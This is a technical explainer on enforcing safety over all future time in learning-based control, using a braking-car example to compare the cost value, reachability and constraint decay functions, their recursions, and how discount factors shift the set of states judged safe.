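# Enforcing safety over all future time in learning-based control by combining the constraints into one

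## The safety requirement and why looking a few steps ahead fails

Safe learning-based control deals with controllers that improve from data and must never break a stated safety limit while they work. A controller reads the state of a machine, such as a car's speed and its distance from an obstacle, and picks an action, such as how hard to brake. A limit such as "never hit the obstacle" applies at every future moment, so it amounts to an infinite list of conditions, which no program can check one by one. Checking only the first few is not enough, because a machine can satisfy the limit for several moments and already be unable to avoid breaking it later. Constraint aggregation replaces the list with one function of the present state, which is at most zero exactly when the whole future is safe.

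### States, policies and values

At each time step, the machine is in a state x, the controller applies an action u, and the dynamics f give the next state, x' = f(x, u). A policy π is a rule that maps each state to an action. If nothing is random, the policy and the starting state determine the whole future trajectory. We assume this is the case until a later section introduces disturbances.

A reward r(x, u) scores each step. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that improve a policy by trying actions and observing the rewards. Its central quantity is the value function, the sum of all future rewards from a state under a policy:

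V(x₀) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight and keeps the infinite sum finite. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. The sum also obeys a one-step recursion, V(x) = r(x, π(x)) + γV(x'), so a program can learn V from single steps instead of complete, infinite trajectories. After each step, it compares its estimate V(x) with the reward plus the discounted estimate at x', and moves the first towards the second. The same method is used later for safety.

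*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) calls control "learning-based" when data from the robot itself are used to build or modify the controller. The dynamics, the task's cost function and the safety constraints may each be partly unknown at the start. For instance, the mass distribution of a delivery robot's load may be unknown. Control theory has traditionally started from a given model and proved guarantees for known conditions, while reinforcement learning has started from data and adapted well but with few guarantees. *FAITH* (2026), a recent paper on safe learning for high-dimensional systems, treats the dynamics f as wholly unknown.

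### The braking car and its constraint

A small example carries most of the ideas. It comes from a tutorial by researchers at Tsinghua University, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. The work first went online in April 2024 as *The Feasibility of Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2024). A car drives straight at a fixed obstacle. Its state has two parts, the distance d to the obstacle in metres and the speed v in metres per second. One step lasts 0.1 s, and the only action is the acceleration a, between −10 m/s² (full braking) and 0:

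d' = d − 0.1v

v' = v + 0.1a

The reward is −a², so the penalty for braking grows with the square of the deceleration. With γ = 0.99, the policy that brakes fully until the car stops has a value of about −865 at 9 m/s and −956 at 10 m/s. The recursion gives the second value from the first: −956 ≈ −100 + 0.99 × (−865).

Left to the reward alone, the best policy never touches the brake. It scores zero, the highest score possible, and drives into the obstacle. Safety has to enter as a separate requirement, through a constraint function h. For the car h(x) = −d, so h(x) ≤ 0 means that the car has not passed the obstacle. The full problem is then:

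maximise the expected value over starting states, subject to h(xₜ) ≤ 0 for t = 0, 1, 2, … without end.

This is the strictest of the three levels of safety that Brunke and colleagues distinguish. The middle level requires the limit to hold with at least a stated probability, and the weakest only penalizes the controller for breaking it. A common formulation in reinforcement learning, which caps the expected sum of discounted violations, belongs to the weakest level. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, object that this spreads the danger of one state over a whole trajectory. A vehicle can keep a safe average distance from others and still collide with one in a single step.

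No optimiser can handle infinitely many conditions, so designers solve a substitute problem. Yang and colleagues therefore distinguish two constraints, "real-time" and "virtual-time" in the tutorial's terms. The task fixes the real-time constraint, h(xₜ) ≤ 0 for all t. The designer chooses the virtual-time constraint, g(xᵢ) ≤ 0 for i = 0, …, n, where the xᵢ are predicted states and n is finite. The designer may use any g and n, provided g is at least as strict as h for the current state. Most of the difficulty in this field is finding a g that can replace the infinitely many conditions.

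### Which states can stay safe

Full braking reduces the speed by 1 m/s at every step, so a car travelling at 10 m/s needs 0.1·(10 + 9 + … + 1) = 5.5 m to stop. For whole-number speeds the stopping distance is v(v + 1)/20, which gives 1.5 m at 5 m/s and 21 m at 20 m/s. Yang and colleagues use the continuous-time formula v²/20, which gives 5 m at 10 m/s. This is half a metre shorter because, in the stepwise model, the car covers each step at its old speed before the braking takes effect. A car 5.2 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s therefore counts as safe by the formula but ends 0.3 m past the obstacle in the model.

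The maximal safe set contains every state from which some policy can meet the state constraint forever. For the car, these are the states whose distance is at least the stopping distance under full braking. The safe set of a policy contains only the states from which that particular policy meets the constraint forever. For example, a policy that always brakes at half force, −5 m/s², needs twenty steps and 10.5 m to stop from 10 m/s. A car 8 m away at that speed is in the maximal safe set, because full braking would stop it in time, but it is outside the safe set of the half-force policy.

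The safe set of a policy always lies inside the maximal safe set, because if π keeps the machine within the limit forever from x, then at least one policy does. The maximal safe set can be larger than the policy's own, as the half-force car shows. Reward and safety conflict here, since braking at half force takes half the total effort of full braking (20 × 25 against 10 × 100, without discounting). *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) puts safety first by definition. It admits only policies whose safe set equals the maximal one, then looks for the highest value among those. A larger safe set may also help the reward, since it gives the policy more room to find good trajectories.

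The terminology differs between papers. In *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026), "safe set" means the states that satisfy the constraint at this instant, and "feasible set" means what this report calls the safe set of a policy. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, notes that some papers call this feasible set the safe set. The tutorial calls the maximal safe set the "maximum endlessly feasible region".

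### What a short look-ahead misses

The obvious substitute for checking the infinite list of constraints is to set g = h and check only the next n steps. Model predictive control, a standard method in engineering, is a natural way to do this. The controller measures the current state, computes the best sequence of actions over a short horizon subject to the constraints, and applies only the first action. At the next step, it measures the state and solves the problem again (Fink, 2021, *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control*).

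A car 3 m from the obstacle and moving at 10 m/s passes a two-step check, because even without braking its distance falls only to 2 m and then 1 m. But the car needs 5.5 m to stop. Under full braking the distance falls to 2.0, 1.1, 0.3 and then −0.4 m, so the car has hit the obstacle by the fourth step, when it is still moving at 6 m/s. The two-step check therefore accepts a state from which no policy could avoid the crash.

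That error involves a car that no controller could have saved, but the check can also make a safe car unsafe. If a car starts 6 m away at 10 m/s, half a metre more than it needs, and the controller minimises effort subject to the two-step check, coasting is the best action as long as it passes the check.

| Step | Distance at 10 m/s | Two-step problem has a solution | Full braking would still stop the car |
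|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 m | yes | yes |
| 1 | 5 m | yes | no |
| 2 | 4 m | yes | no |
| 3 | 3 m | yes | no |
| 4 | 2 m | yes | no |
| 5 | 1 m | no | no |

The car leaves the maximal safe set after a single step, and from then on it can no longer be kept safe indefinitely. The optimisation still returns a solution until step 5, when the problem becomes infeasible, four steps after the car left the set. Yang and colleagues call this the infeasibility phenomenon. They show that the same thing happens with a predictive controller with a five-step horizon, which ends up braking as hard as it can when braking no longer helps.

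The paper distinguishes between initial and endless feasibility. A state is initially feasible if some policy satisfies the designer's constraint from it now. It is endlessly feasible if every later problem also has a solution, whichever admissible solutions the optimiser picks. That last condition matters because the optimiser picks by reward. At 6 m, braking at once would have worked, but the optimiser chose another solution because of the effort term.

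A theorem in the tutorial shows that if the designer's constraint is weaker than the full infinite list, loosening it further can only enlarge the initially feasible region and can only shrink the endlessly feasible one. The maximal safe set lies between the two. A short look-ahead therefore makes the first region too large and the second too small, as in the example of the two cars. If the constraint is stricter than the full list, this ordering is not guaranteed, and tightening g may or may not enlarge the endlessly feasible region.

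Looking further ahead helps, and a later section reports how much, but the horizon needed depends on the state. At 10 m/s, a car 5.4 m away passes a nine-step check, because nine steps of full braking use up exactly 5.4 m, and it fails only at ten. At 20 m/s, the check needs about twenty steps. These horizons can be worked out on paper for a car. *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set* (2023) points out that a sufficiently long horizon also guarantees safety for a general nonlinear machine, but that the length needed is generally unknown.

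### The repair in model predictive control

The two-step controller lacked recursive feasibility, the property that if the optimisation has a solution at one step, it also has one at the next. Control engineers usually secure this property with a control invariant set, which is a set of states where each state has some allowed action that keeps the machine in the set. If every state in the set also satisfies h(x) ≤ 0, a machine inside it can stay safe forever by taking such an action at each step.

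The designer adds a terminal constraint that requires every plan to end inside an invariant set. Fink explains why this works. Suppose the optimiser has found a plan of N steps, and the machine carries out the first action. The remaining N − 1 steps are still valid, and because the plan ended in the invariant set, some further action keeps the machine inside it. Adding that action to the remaining steps gives a valid N-step plan for the new problem, and the same reasoning applies at every later step. The argument assumes that the model is exact and nothing disturbs the machine.

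For the car, the simplest control invariant set is a standstill, with v = 0 and d ≥ 0, since a stationary car that does nothing stays where it is. Requiring plans to end in this set makes them safe, but a five-step plan then exists only for speeds up to 5 m/s, because the brakes remove 1 m/s per step. A car at 10 m/s has no solution, even with 100 m of open road ahead. *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set* notes that ending plans at rest can, in general, drastically shrink the range of starting states. A larger invariant set would solve the problem, but for nonlinear systems such sets are extremely hard, perhaps impossible, to compute.

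One workaround is to let the plan break the terminal constraint at a heavy penalty. According to *Parallel-Constraint Model Predictive Control* (2025), this may restore a solution for the time being, but it does not guarantee that the machine will meet the constraint again later. Perez, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints*, drop the terminal constraint and add the weighted cost of further predicted steps to the objective. They certify regions in which the problem stays solvable, and these regions grow with the weight. Their coverage result applies to states that the controller can steer close to the target within the horizon, so the length of the horizon still matters.

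### Policies in the middle of training

All this theory applies to a controller that solves the optimisation at every step. Some variants require only a valid solution rather than the best one, but they still assume that the action comes from a plan that satisfies the constraint. A reinforcement learning policy comes with no such guarantee. It is typically a neural network that starts with random parameters and changes with each update, and until training has converged it may break the constraint in states where a valid solution exists.

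The half-force policy can stand in for a network halfway through training. Suppose the car starts 8 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s. A predictive controller with a long enough horizon finds a solution, since the car can stop in 5.5 m, so a feasibility analysis of the optimisation problem gives a positive result. That result is correct, but it doesn't apply to the half-trained policy that is driving the car, which hits the obstacle in the eleventh step at 5 m/s. Yang and colleagues show the same failure in a learned policy. After 50 training steps, their policy satisfies the designer's constraint at first, violates it one step later while the car is still short of the obstacle, and crashes further on. After 10,000 training steps, the whole trajectory satisfies the constraint.

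The safe set of such an unfinished policy is useful for two practical reasons. First, if learning takes place on a real machine, engineers need to know which states they can safely run the current policy from. Brunke and colleagues count safety during learning among the central demands of robotics, because failures break hardware. Second, the set can help the training algorithm. *Feasible Policy Iteration* explains that methods that impose one fixed constraint throughout training often find no update that satisfies it early on, when the policy is still poor. They then work only on reducing violations, and the policy learns little about its task until the constraint holds everywhere. With the current policy's safe set, an algorithm can improve reward inside the set and safety outside it.

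Yu and colleagues defined a policy's own safe set, and the largest such set, in 2022, as the tutorial acknowledges. The tutorial mainly adds the second constraint, which the algorithm uses during training, and an account of how the sets under that constraint relate to the sets under the real one.

### Two ways to cover the whole future

Both remedies in the tutorial use a feasibility function F, a function of the state whose region F(x) ≤ 0 should contain only states that can stay safe forever. The first remedy makes this region a control invariant set and requires an action at every step that keeps the next state inside it. Looking one step ahead is then enough to ensure safety for all future time. For the car, the region d ≥ v(v + 1)/20 is control invariant because a car on its boundary that brakes fully is on the boundary again at the next step, moving 1 m/s slower. Barrier functions,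 which also limit how fast F may rise from one step to the next, belong to this family. Yang and colleagues recommend the approach for systems with few state variables and known dynamics, where it can provide a proof of safety. Its weakness, shared with predictive control, is that someone has to find the set, and a set that is easy to find may leave out many states that can also stay safe forever.

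Constraint aggregation instead starts from the trajectory. For a fixed policy π, it defines a function F so that F(x) ≤ 0 exactly when h(xₜ) ≤ 0 at every future step from x under π. The infinite list of constraints then becomes, in the words of *Safe Score Matching* (2026), "a constraint on the initial state". For the car under full braking, F(x) = v(v + 1)/20 − d has this property. It equals −0.5 for the car at 6 m and 2.5 for the one at 3 m. Hardly any machine allows such a formula, but F can also be learned. The usual aggregates (a discounted sum of violations, the largest value of h along the way, or γ raised to the number of steps to the first violation) obey one-step recursions like that of the value function, so a program can learn them from observed transitions without a model of the dynamics. Because F is defined for a given policy, it also applies to partly trained ones. In principle,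 the method can recover the maximal safe set of any system. But a neural network only approximates F, and Yang and colleagues concede that these errors may let the machine drift out of the region that the network marks as safe. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also points out that aggregation combines the constraints over time but still leaves one condition for each of infinitely many states.

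## Choosing a function that combines all future constraints

When there is no formula like the braking car's, designers build F from the trajectory. The tutorial by Yang and colleagues lists the three usual aggregates: the cost value function adds up future violations, the reachability function takes the largest future value of h, and the constraint decay function depends on how soon the first violation occurs. For a given policy, all three mark exactly the same states as safe, but they assign different values to those states. This affects how easily a program can compute the function and what an engineer can do with the result.

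We can compare them using a car that is 5.2 m from the obstacle and moving at 10 m/s. Its policy is to brake fully until it stops, which takes ten steps.

| Step | Speed (m/s) | Distance d (m) | h = −d | Violation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5.2 | −5.2 | no |
| 1 | 9 | 4.2 | −4.2 | no |
| 2 | 8 | 3.3 | −3.3 | no |
| 3 | 7 | 2.5 | −2.5 | no |
| 4 | 6 | 1.8 | −1.8 | no |
| 5 | 5 | 1.2 | −1.2 | no |
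| 6 | 4 | 0.7 | −0.7 | no |
| 7 | 3 | 0.3 | −0.3 | no |
| 8 | 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | no |
| 9 | 1 | −0.2 | 0.2 | yes |
| 10 and after | 0 | −0.3 | 0.3 | yes |

At step 8 the car just touches the obstacle, which the constraint h ≤ 0 still allows. The car first violates the constraint at step 9. It then stops 0.3 m too far and stays there, so every later step is also a violation.

### Adding up the violations

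The cost value function needs a cost signal c(x), which is 1 if h(x) > 0 and 0 otherwise. It is the discounted sum of this signal along the trajectory:

F(x₀) = c(x₀) + γc(x₁) + γ²c(x₂) + …

No term can be negative, and every weight γᵗ is positive. The sum is therefore at most zero only if every term is zero, which means h(xₜ) ≤ 0 at every step. Conversely, if the constraint always holds, every term is zero and so is the sum. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states the same equivalence as its first proposition. For the car, with γ = 0.99, the sum runs from step 9 onwards and is 0.99⁹/0.01, or about 91.4.

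Adding up h itself can make an unsafe trajectory look safe, because the negative values from the safe part offset the positive ones. For example, a car that starts 5.4 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s ends 0.1 m past it, yet the discounted sum of its h values is about −11.5, which would class it as safe. Replacing h with c prevents this. A graded cost such as max{h, 0} also works, since it too is positive exactly when the constraint fails, and it shows how serious each violation is.

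The function has the same form as the value function of ordinary reinforcement learning, with costs in place of rewards, and it obeys the same kind of recursion:

F(x) = c(x) + γF(x')

Yu and colleagues' objection to capping such a sum on average does not apply to a cap of zero at each state, because even one violation makes the sum positive, which exceeds the cap.

### Taking the worst value

The reachability function is the largest value that h takes from now on:

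F(x₀) = max h(xₜ) over all t ≥ 0

The largest value of h(xₜ) is at most zero exactly when every value is. An infinite trajectory may have no largest value, for instance when a machine keeps getting closer to a limit without reaching it. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on safety for humanoid robots, therefore uses the supremum, the smallest number that no h(xₜ) exceeds. The supremum is also at most zero exactly when every h(xₜ) is.

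The name comes from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, a branch of control theory that finds all states from which a system can reach a given target set. Here the target is the set of states that violate the constraint. In continuous time, the function solves a Hamilton-Jacobi partial differential equation.

When the car starts from 5.2 m, the largest value of h is 0.3, the distance in metres by which it overshoots. From 6 m, the same policy stops the car 0.5 m short, so F = −0.5. The formula v(v + 1)/20 − d gives both numbers directly, because the distance never increases under full braking, so the last value of h is the largest.

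Splitting off the present step gives the recursion. The worst value from now on is either the present one or the worst from the next state on:

F(x) = max{h(x), F(x')}

Yu and colleagues proved this form for any policy. They credit an earlier version, which covers only the safest possible policy, to *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning* (Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues, 2019).

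### Counting the steps to the first violation

The constraint decay function is F(x₀) = γᴺ, where N is the number of steps until the first violation under the policy. A state that already violates the constraint has N = 0 and F = 1. If no violation ever occurs, N is infinite and F = 0. Since γᴺ is positive for any finite N, F(x₀) ≤ 0 exactly when every future constraint holds.

For the car, N = 9 and F = 0.99⁹, about 0.914. An engineer can also read the time of the crash from this value, since the logarithm of F divided by the logarithm of γ returns N. Nine steps of 0.1 s leave 0.9 s. The recursion is:

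F(x) = c(x) + (1 − c(x)) γF(x')

In a violating state, c(x) = 1, so the second term is zero and F = 1, whatever happens afterwards. In any other state, the first term is zero and F is γ times its value at the next state, because the first violation is one step further away. This recursion differs from the one for the cost value function only by the factor 1 − c(x), which keeps violations after the first from adding to F.

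Yang and colleagues note that the constraint decay function resembles the "safety critic" of other papers, which estimates the probability of a future violation in a system with random behaviour. The constraint decay function assumes that nothing is random, so a value of 0.914 means a certain crash in nine steps rather than a 91.4% chance of one.

The car's cost value is exactly 100 times its decay value because the car never leaves the obstacle. If the car broke the constraint only at step 9, both functions would equal 0.914. In general, the cost value lies between γᴺ and γᴺ/(1 − γ), depending on how many violations follow the first.

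### Three properties of a usable recursion

Each of these recursions uses an operator, written Rπ in the literature, that takes any guess for the function and returns a new guess, computed at each state from h and the old guess at the next state. *Feasible Policy Iteration*, by Yang and colleagues, defines a feasibility function of a policy as a function that is at most zero on the policy's safe set and positive everywhere else, and that comes with an operator that has three properties.

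The true function must be a fixed point of the operator, meaning that applying the operator to it returns it unchanged. Each recursion above is this condition written out for its own function. Without this property, a program that had found the true function would move away from it at the next update.

The operator must be monotonic, meaning that if one guess is at most as large as another at every state, it stays so after the operator acts on both. Raising the estimated danger at the next state can therefore never lower the estimate at the current state. All three recursions have this property, which makes it possible to compare policies.

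Finally, the operator must be a contraction. The distance between two guesses F and G is the largest difference between them at any state, and one application of the operator must reduce this distance at least by the factor γ:

max |RπF − RπG| ≤ γ max |F − G|

Banach's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that the operator has exactly one fixed point and that applying it repeatedly converges to that point from any starting guess. To show that the operator is a contraction for the cost value function, we apply it to two guesses and subtract the results. The c(x) terms cancel, leaving γ times the difference between the guesses at x'. The same holds for the constraint decay function at safe states. At violating states, the operator sets both guesses to 1, so their difference is zero.

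With γ = 0.99, the cost value function can be as large as 100. A program that starts from zero at every state may therefore be off by 100 at first, and it takes 459 rounds to guarantee an error below 1. From the same start, the constraint decay function is exact after k rounds at every state whose first violation is fewer than k steps ahead, so the car's value of 0.914 appears in round 10. Both functions become positive at the car's starting state in that round, which is enough to classify the state as unsafe.

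Read literally, the definition in *Feasible Policy Iteration* is easy to satisfy. Whatever the true function is, an operator that moves every guess a fixed fraction of the way towards it has all three properties, but running that operator requires already knowing the function. The definition becomes demanding when the operator may use only h, γ and the next state.

If the number of states is finite, the cost value function and the constraint decay function can be computed without iteration. Their recursions are systems of linear equations with one unknown per state, and Yang and colleagues write both solutions using matrix inverses. This is practical for small problems. When there are too many states to list, a program has to approximate the function by repeated updates, and the contraction property becomes essential.

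### Why the maximum fails the test

The recursion for the reachability function has the right fixed point and is monotonic, but it is not a contraction, as the last row of the table shows. The car in that row is stationary, so x' = x and each recursion becomes an equation for a single number. The cost value function satisfies F = 1 + 0.99F, whose only solution is 100. The constraint decay function is 1. The reachability function satisfies F = max{0.3, F}, which is true for every number from 0.3 upwards.

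The same thing happens to the car that stops safely half a metre short. Its equation is F = max{−0.5, F}, which holds for the correct value of −0.5 but also for 1 or 50. If a program starts with a guess of 1 at every state, it computes 1 along this car's whole trajectory in every round, so it never stops classing the safe car as unsafe.

*A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) gives the general argument, using the opposite sign and therefore a minimum instead of a maximum. With the signs used here, if h never exceeds some number L, then any constant greater than L solves the recursion, because the maximum of h(x) and that constant is the constant. The operator therefore has infinitely many fixed points, so it can't be a contraction, which has only one.

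Taking the maximum never increases the distance between two guesses, however. *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability* (2025) shows this by setting a = h(x) in the inequality |max{a, b} − max{a, c}| ≤ |b − c|, which holds for any three numbers. The distance may stay the same, as it does between the constant guesses 50 and 51.

The traditional remedy is to choose the starting guess carefully. If the program starts from F = h, then after k rounds its estimate is the largest value of h over the present step and the next k steps. For the car starting from 5.2 m, the estimate begins at −5.2 and reaches 0 in round 8, 0.2 in round 9, and the correct 0.3 in round 10. A guess that is too low everywhere also works, because h(x) replaces it in the first round, so only overestimates can persist.

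Akametalu and colleagues object that this ties the program to one starting point. An engineer who has solved the problem for one aircraft cannot safely reuse the solution as a starting guess for a similar aircraft, although doing so would save time. The difficulty is greater for a learned function, because training constantly produces estimation errors, including overestimates, and the undiscounted recursion is not guaranteed to remove them. Chen and colleagues therefore call the recursion unsuitable as a direct source of learning targets.

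Fisac and colleagues restored the contraction by adding a discount factor to the recursion, but this changed the function the recursion defines. According to *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026), earlier discounted recursions either were contractions or kept the exact meaning of reachability, but no single recursion did both.

### From one policy to the best policy

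So far F has described a fixed policy. To find the maximal safe set, one needs the lowest value that any policy can achieve from each state, which the literature writes F*. Its recursions follow from the earlier ones by choosing the action u that leads to the lowest value at the next state, x' = f(x, u):

| Function | Recursion for the best policy |
|---|---|
| Cost value | F*(x) = c(x) + γ minᵤ F*(x') |
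| Reachability | F*(x) = max{h(x), minᵤ F*(x')} |
| Constraint decay | F*(x) = c(x) + (1 − c(x)) γ minᵤ F*(x') |

*Feasible Policy Iteration* proves that one policy can achieve the minimum at all states at once. This is not obvious, since different states might require different policies. The proof also shows what the three properties are for.

Every policy's function is at least F*. By the fixed-point property and monotonicity, it is also at least the result of applying that policy's operator to F*. The policy that picks the best action everywhere therefore has an operator that maps F* to a function no larger than F*. By monotonicity, each further application of this operator gives at most the previous result, and by the contraction property the sequence converges to the policy's own function. That function is therefore at most F*. Since every policy's function is also at least F*, the two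 are equal.

The last part of the argument depends on the contraction property, so it does not apply to the undiscounted maximum. The undiscounted maximum still satisfies the recursion in the table, but so do large constant functions.

For the car at 5.2 m, taking the minimum over policies does not change the values of the three functions, because full braking already gives the lowest value of each. It keeps the car further from the obstacle at every step than any other policy would. The three values are positive, so the state is outside the maximal safe set.

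In a safe state, the choice of function affects which actions minimise it. Suppose the car is 100 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s. The reachability function is −94.5 if the car brakes fully at once and −93.5 if it coasts for one step first, so a policy that minimises this function brakes at once, even with 100 m of open road ahead. Yu and colleagues warn that solving for F* alone gives a policy that always seeks the lowest possible violation and ignores the task. They note that the safest action is needed only on the boundary of the safe set. The cost value and constraint decay functions are zero whether the car brakes at once or coasts first, so the policy can choose between these actions by reward. Yang and colleagues obtain the same freedom for any feasibility function by replacing F with max{F, 0}.

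Outside the safe set, the functions can rank actions differently. For example, a robot that must break its limit at the next step might be able to exceed it either by 2 units for a single step or by 0.1 units for ever. The cost value function is 0.99 for the short violation and 99 for the permanent one, so minimising it selects the short one. The reachability function is 2 for the short violation and 0.1 for the permanent one, so minimising it selects the permanent one. The constraint decay function is 0.99 for both and does not distinguish them.

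The sum makes sense when a brief violation is tolerable and returning to safety matters most. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* argues this for its own method, which minimises the discounted sum outside the safe set. Under some assumptions, the method guarantees that the machine re-enters the safe set whenever possible, with the least total violation on the way. The maximum is better when the damage depends on the worst moment, as with the force of an impact.

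### Matching the function to the safety signal

The available measurements often determine which function to use. A contact sensor detects only whether the robot has hit something, so h might be −1 before contact and 1 after it. The reachability function can then take only those two values, which indicate whether a collision will happen but not how near the robot is to one. The cost value and constraint decay functions lose no information with this signal, because they use only the sign of h. The cost value function also reflects how long violations last, and the constraint decay function reflects how soon they start.

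If the sensor measures a distance, the maximum can use that measurement. Yang and colleagues recommend the reachability function for tasks with continuous constraints, saying it represents the safe set more accurately, while the cost value function is usually used with yes/no signals. The rows below show why, using the car, which always starts at 10 m/s under full braking, with γ = 0.99.

| Starting distance | Distance after stopping | Cost value | Reachability | Constraint decay |
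|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | −2.5 m | 96.1 | 2.5 | 0.961 |
| 5.2 m | −0.3 m | 91.4 | 0.3 | 0.914 |
| 5.49 m | −0.01 m | 90.4 | 0.01 | 0.904 |
| 5.5 m | 0 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 m | 0.5 m | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

Between 5.49 m and 5.5 m, the constraint decay function drops from 0.904 to 0, and the cost value function drops from 90.4 to 0. A neural network tends to blur such a jump, but this jump is the boundary it has to locate. The reachability function passes through zero smoothly, so a small error in F moves the boundary only a little. For example, an error of 0.05 shifts it by 5 cm.

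Real tasks may combine both kinds of signal. For a walking humanoid that must avoid moving obstacles, Chen and colleagues use a distance term that rises from −1 to 0 as an obstacle approaches, a contact term that jumps from −1 to 1 when a ball hits the robot, and a balance term based on the robot's height and posture. Their h is the largest of the three, so one function covers both falls and collisions. Yu and colleagues show that the maximum can also handle a limit on a running total, such as energy use. The designer includes the remaining allowance in the state and sets h to minus that amount, so exceeding the limit counts as a violation.

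Only the reachability function is negative inside the safe set, so only it gives a safety margin there. At 6 m and 10 m/s, the car has a margin of half a metre, and going 1 m/s faster would reduce it by 1.1 m. The cost value and constraint decay functions are zero at both 6 m and 100 m. Chen and colleagues regard the margin as essential because a controller can use it to decide when to switch to a recovery policy, and can use its slope to limit the next action. *Feasible Policy Iteration* does not need the margin because its algorithm uses F only to find the boundary of the safe set and to reduce violations outside it, so clipping the negative values does no harm.

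The margin has the units of h, so replacing −d with −d³ keeps the same safe set but turns a margin of 0.5 into 0.125. The margin also depends on the policy. For a car 8 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s, the reachability function is −2.5 under full braking and +2.5 under the half-force policy. A comfortable margin under one policy therefore doesn't show whether the car would be safe if another policy took over.

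## Setting the discount factor, the threshold and the cost budget

In theory, F(x) ≤ 0 holds exactly when the whole future is safe. A learned F is less accurate, partly because of numbers that the designer has to choose. A program needs a discount factor to learn the reachability function reliably. The cost value and constraint decay functions need a tolerance, because they equal zero at every safe state and a neural network almost never outputs exactly zero. In much of the reinforcement learning literature, the controller also has a small budget of violations. All of these choices make learning easier but let some unsafe states pass as safe, and for the braking car we can work out which ones.

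### Discounting the maximum

The plain recursion for the reachability function, F(x) = max{h(x), F(x')}, is not a contraction, so overestimates can survive in it forever. Fisac and colleagues replaced it with:

F(x) = (1 − γ)h(x) + γ max{h(x), F(x')}

Chen and colleagues interpret γ as the probability that the episode continues. With probability 1 − γ, the episode ends at the current state, and only the current value of h counts. Otherwise, the episode continues and the old recursion applies.

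This converges because each round shrinks the distance between any two guesses to at most γ times what it was. The term (1 − γ)h(x) is the same for both guesses, and the maximum, which never increases their distance, is now multiplied by γ. For the car standing 0.3 m past the obstacle, the equation F = 0.01 × 0.3 + 0.99 × max{0.3, F} has only one solution, 0.3. A wrong guess of 50 now loses 1% of its excess in each round and comes within 1 cm of the correct value after 847 rounds.

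Two papers from 2026 build on this result. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, by Rao, Jayanth and colleagues including Fisac, proves the contraction for a policy that faces worst-case disturbances. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* proves it for the best achievable value in emergency manoeuvres. In both, the recursion regains the exact meaning of reachability only as γ approaches 1.

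### What the discount does to the braking car

The car that starts 5.2 m away at 10 m/s and brakes fully ends 0.3 m past the obstacle, so its true value is 0.3. To find the discounted value, we start at the standstill and work backwards. At step 9, for example, the discounted value with γ = 0.99 is 0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99 × 0.3 = 0.299.

| Step | h | F with γ = 0.99 | F with γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
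| 10 and after | 0.3 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 9 | 0.2 | 0.299 | 0.295 |
| 8 | 0.0 | 0.296 | 0.280 |
| 7 | −0.3 | 0.290 | 0.251 |
| 6 | −0.7 | 0.280 | 0.204 |
| 5 | −1.2 | 0.265 | 0.133 |
| 4 | −1.8 | 0.245 | 0.037 |
| 3 | −2.5 | 0.217 | −0.090 |
| 2 | −3.3 | 0.182 | −0.251 |
| 1 | −4.2 | 0.138 | −0.448 |
| 0 | −5.2 | 0.085 | −0.686 |

With γ = 0.99, F is about +0.085 at the starting state, which correctly counts as unsafe. Lowering γ to 0.95 changes F to about −0.69, so the same state wrongly counts as safe. F then turns positive only at step 4, when the car is 1.8 m from the obstacle and moving at 6 m/s, although no policy could have avoided the obstacle even from step 0.

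In this example, h never falls under full braking, so the maximum always selects F(x') and the recursion reduces to (1 − γ)h(x) + γF(x'). F is then a weighted average of all future values of h, in which step t has weight (1 − γ)γᵗ. The safe part of a trajectory therefore offsets the crash, just as it does when we add up h itself. The ten steps before the standstill carry 40% of the weight with γ = 0.95 and just under 10% with γ = 0.99.

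A discount factor of 0.99 is still too low for some cars. A car at 10 m/s that starts 5.4 m from the obstacle ends 0.1 m past it, but its discounted value is −0.115, so it is accepted. At that speed, the accepted region begins at 5.28 m instead of 5.5 m.

The error always has this direction. The weighted sum (1 − γ)h + γ max{h, F(x')} can never exceed max{h, F(x')}, so the discounted function lies at or below the true one at every state. Discounting therefore never excludes a safe state, but it can admit unsafe ones. How many it admits depends on how long the danger takes to develop, as the same calculation at two speeds shows:

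| γ | Shortest accepted distance at 10 m/s (true value 5.5 m) | Shortest accepted distance at 20 m/s (true value 21 m) | Largest possible error in F from a recursion error of 1 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 4.51 m | 14.84 m | 0.2 m |
| 0.99 | 5.28 m | 19.53 m | 1 m |
| 0.999 | 5.48 m | 20.85 m | 10 m |

With γ = 0.95, a car travelling at 20 m/s counts as safe when it is 14.9 m from the obstacle, even though it hits the obstacle at 11 m/s even with maximum braking.

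A stricter threshold can't fully fix this. With γ = 0.99, requiring F ≤ −0.22 instead of F ≤ 0 gives roughly the right boundary at 10 m/s, but the threshold needs to be −1.47 at 20 m/s. Using −1.47 at 10 m/s would exclude cars between 5.5 and 6.75 m, which are safe.

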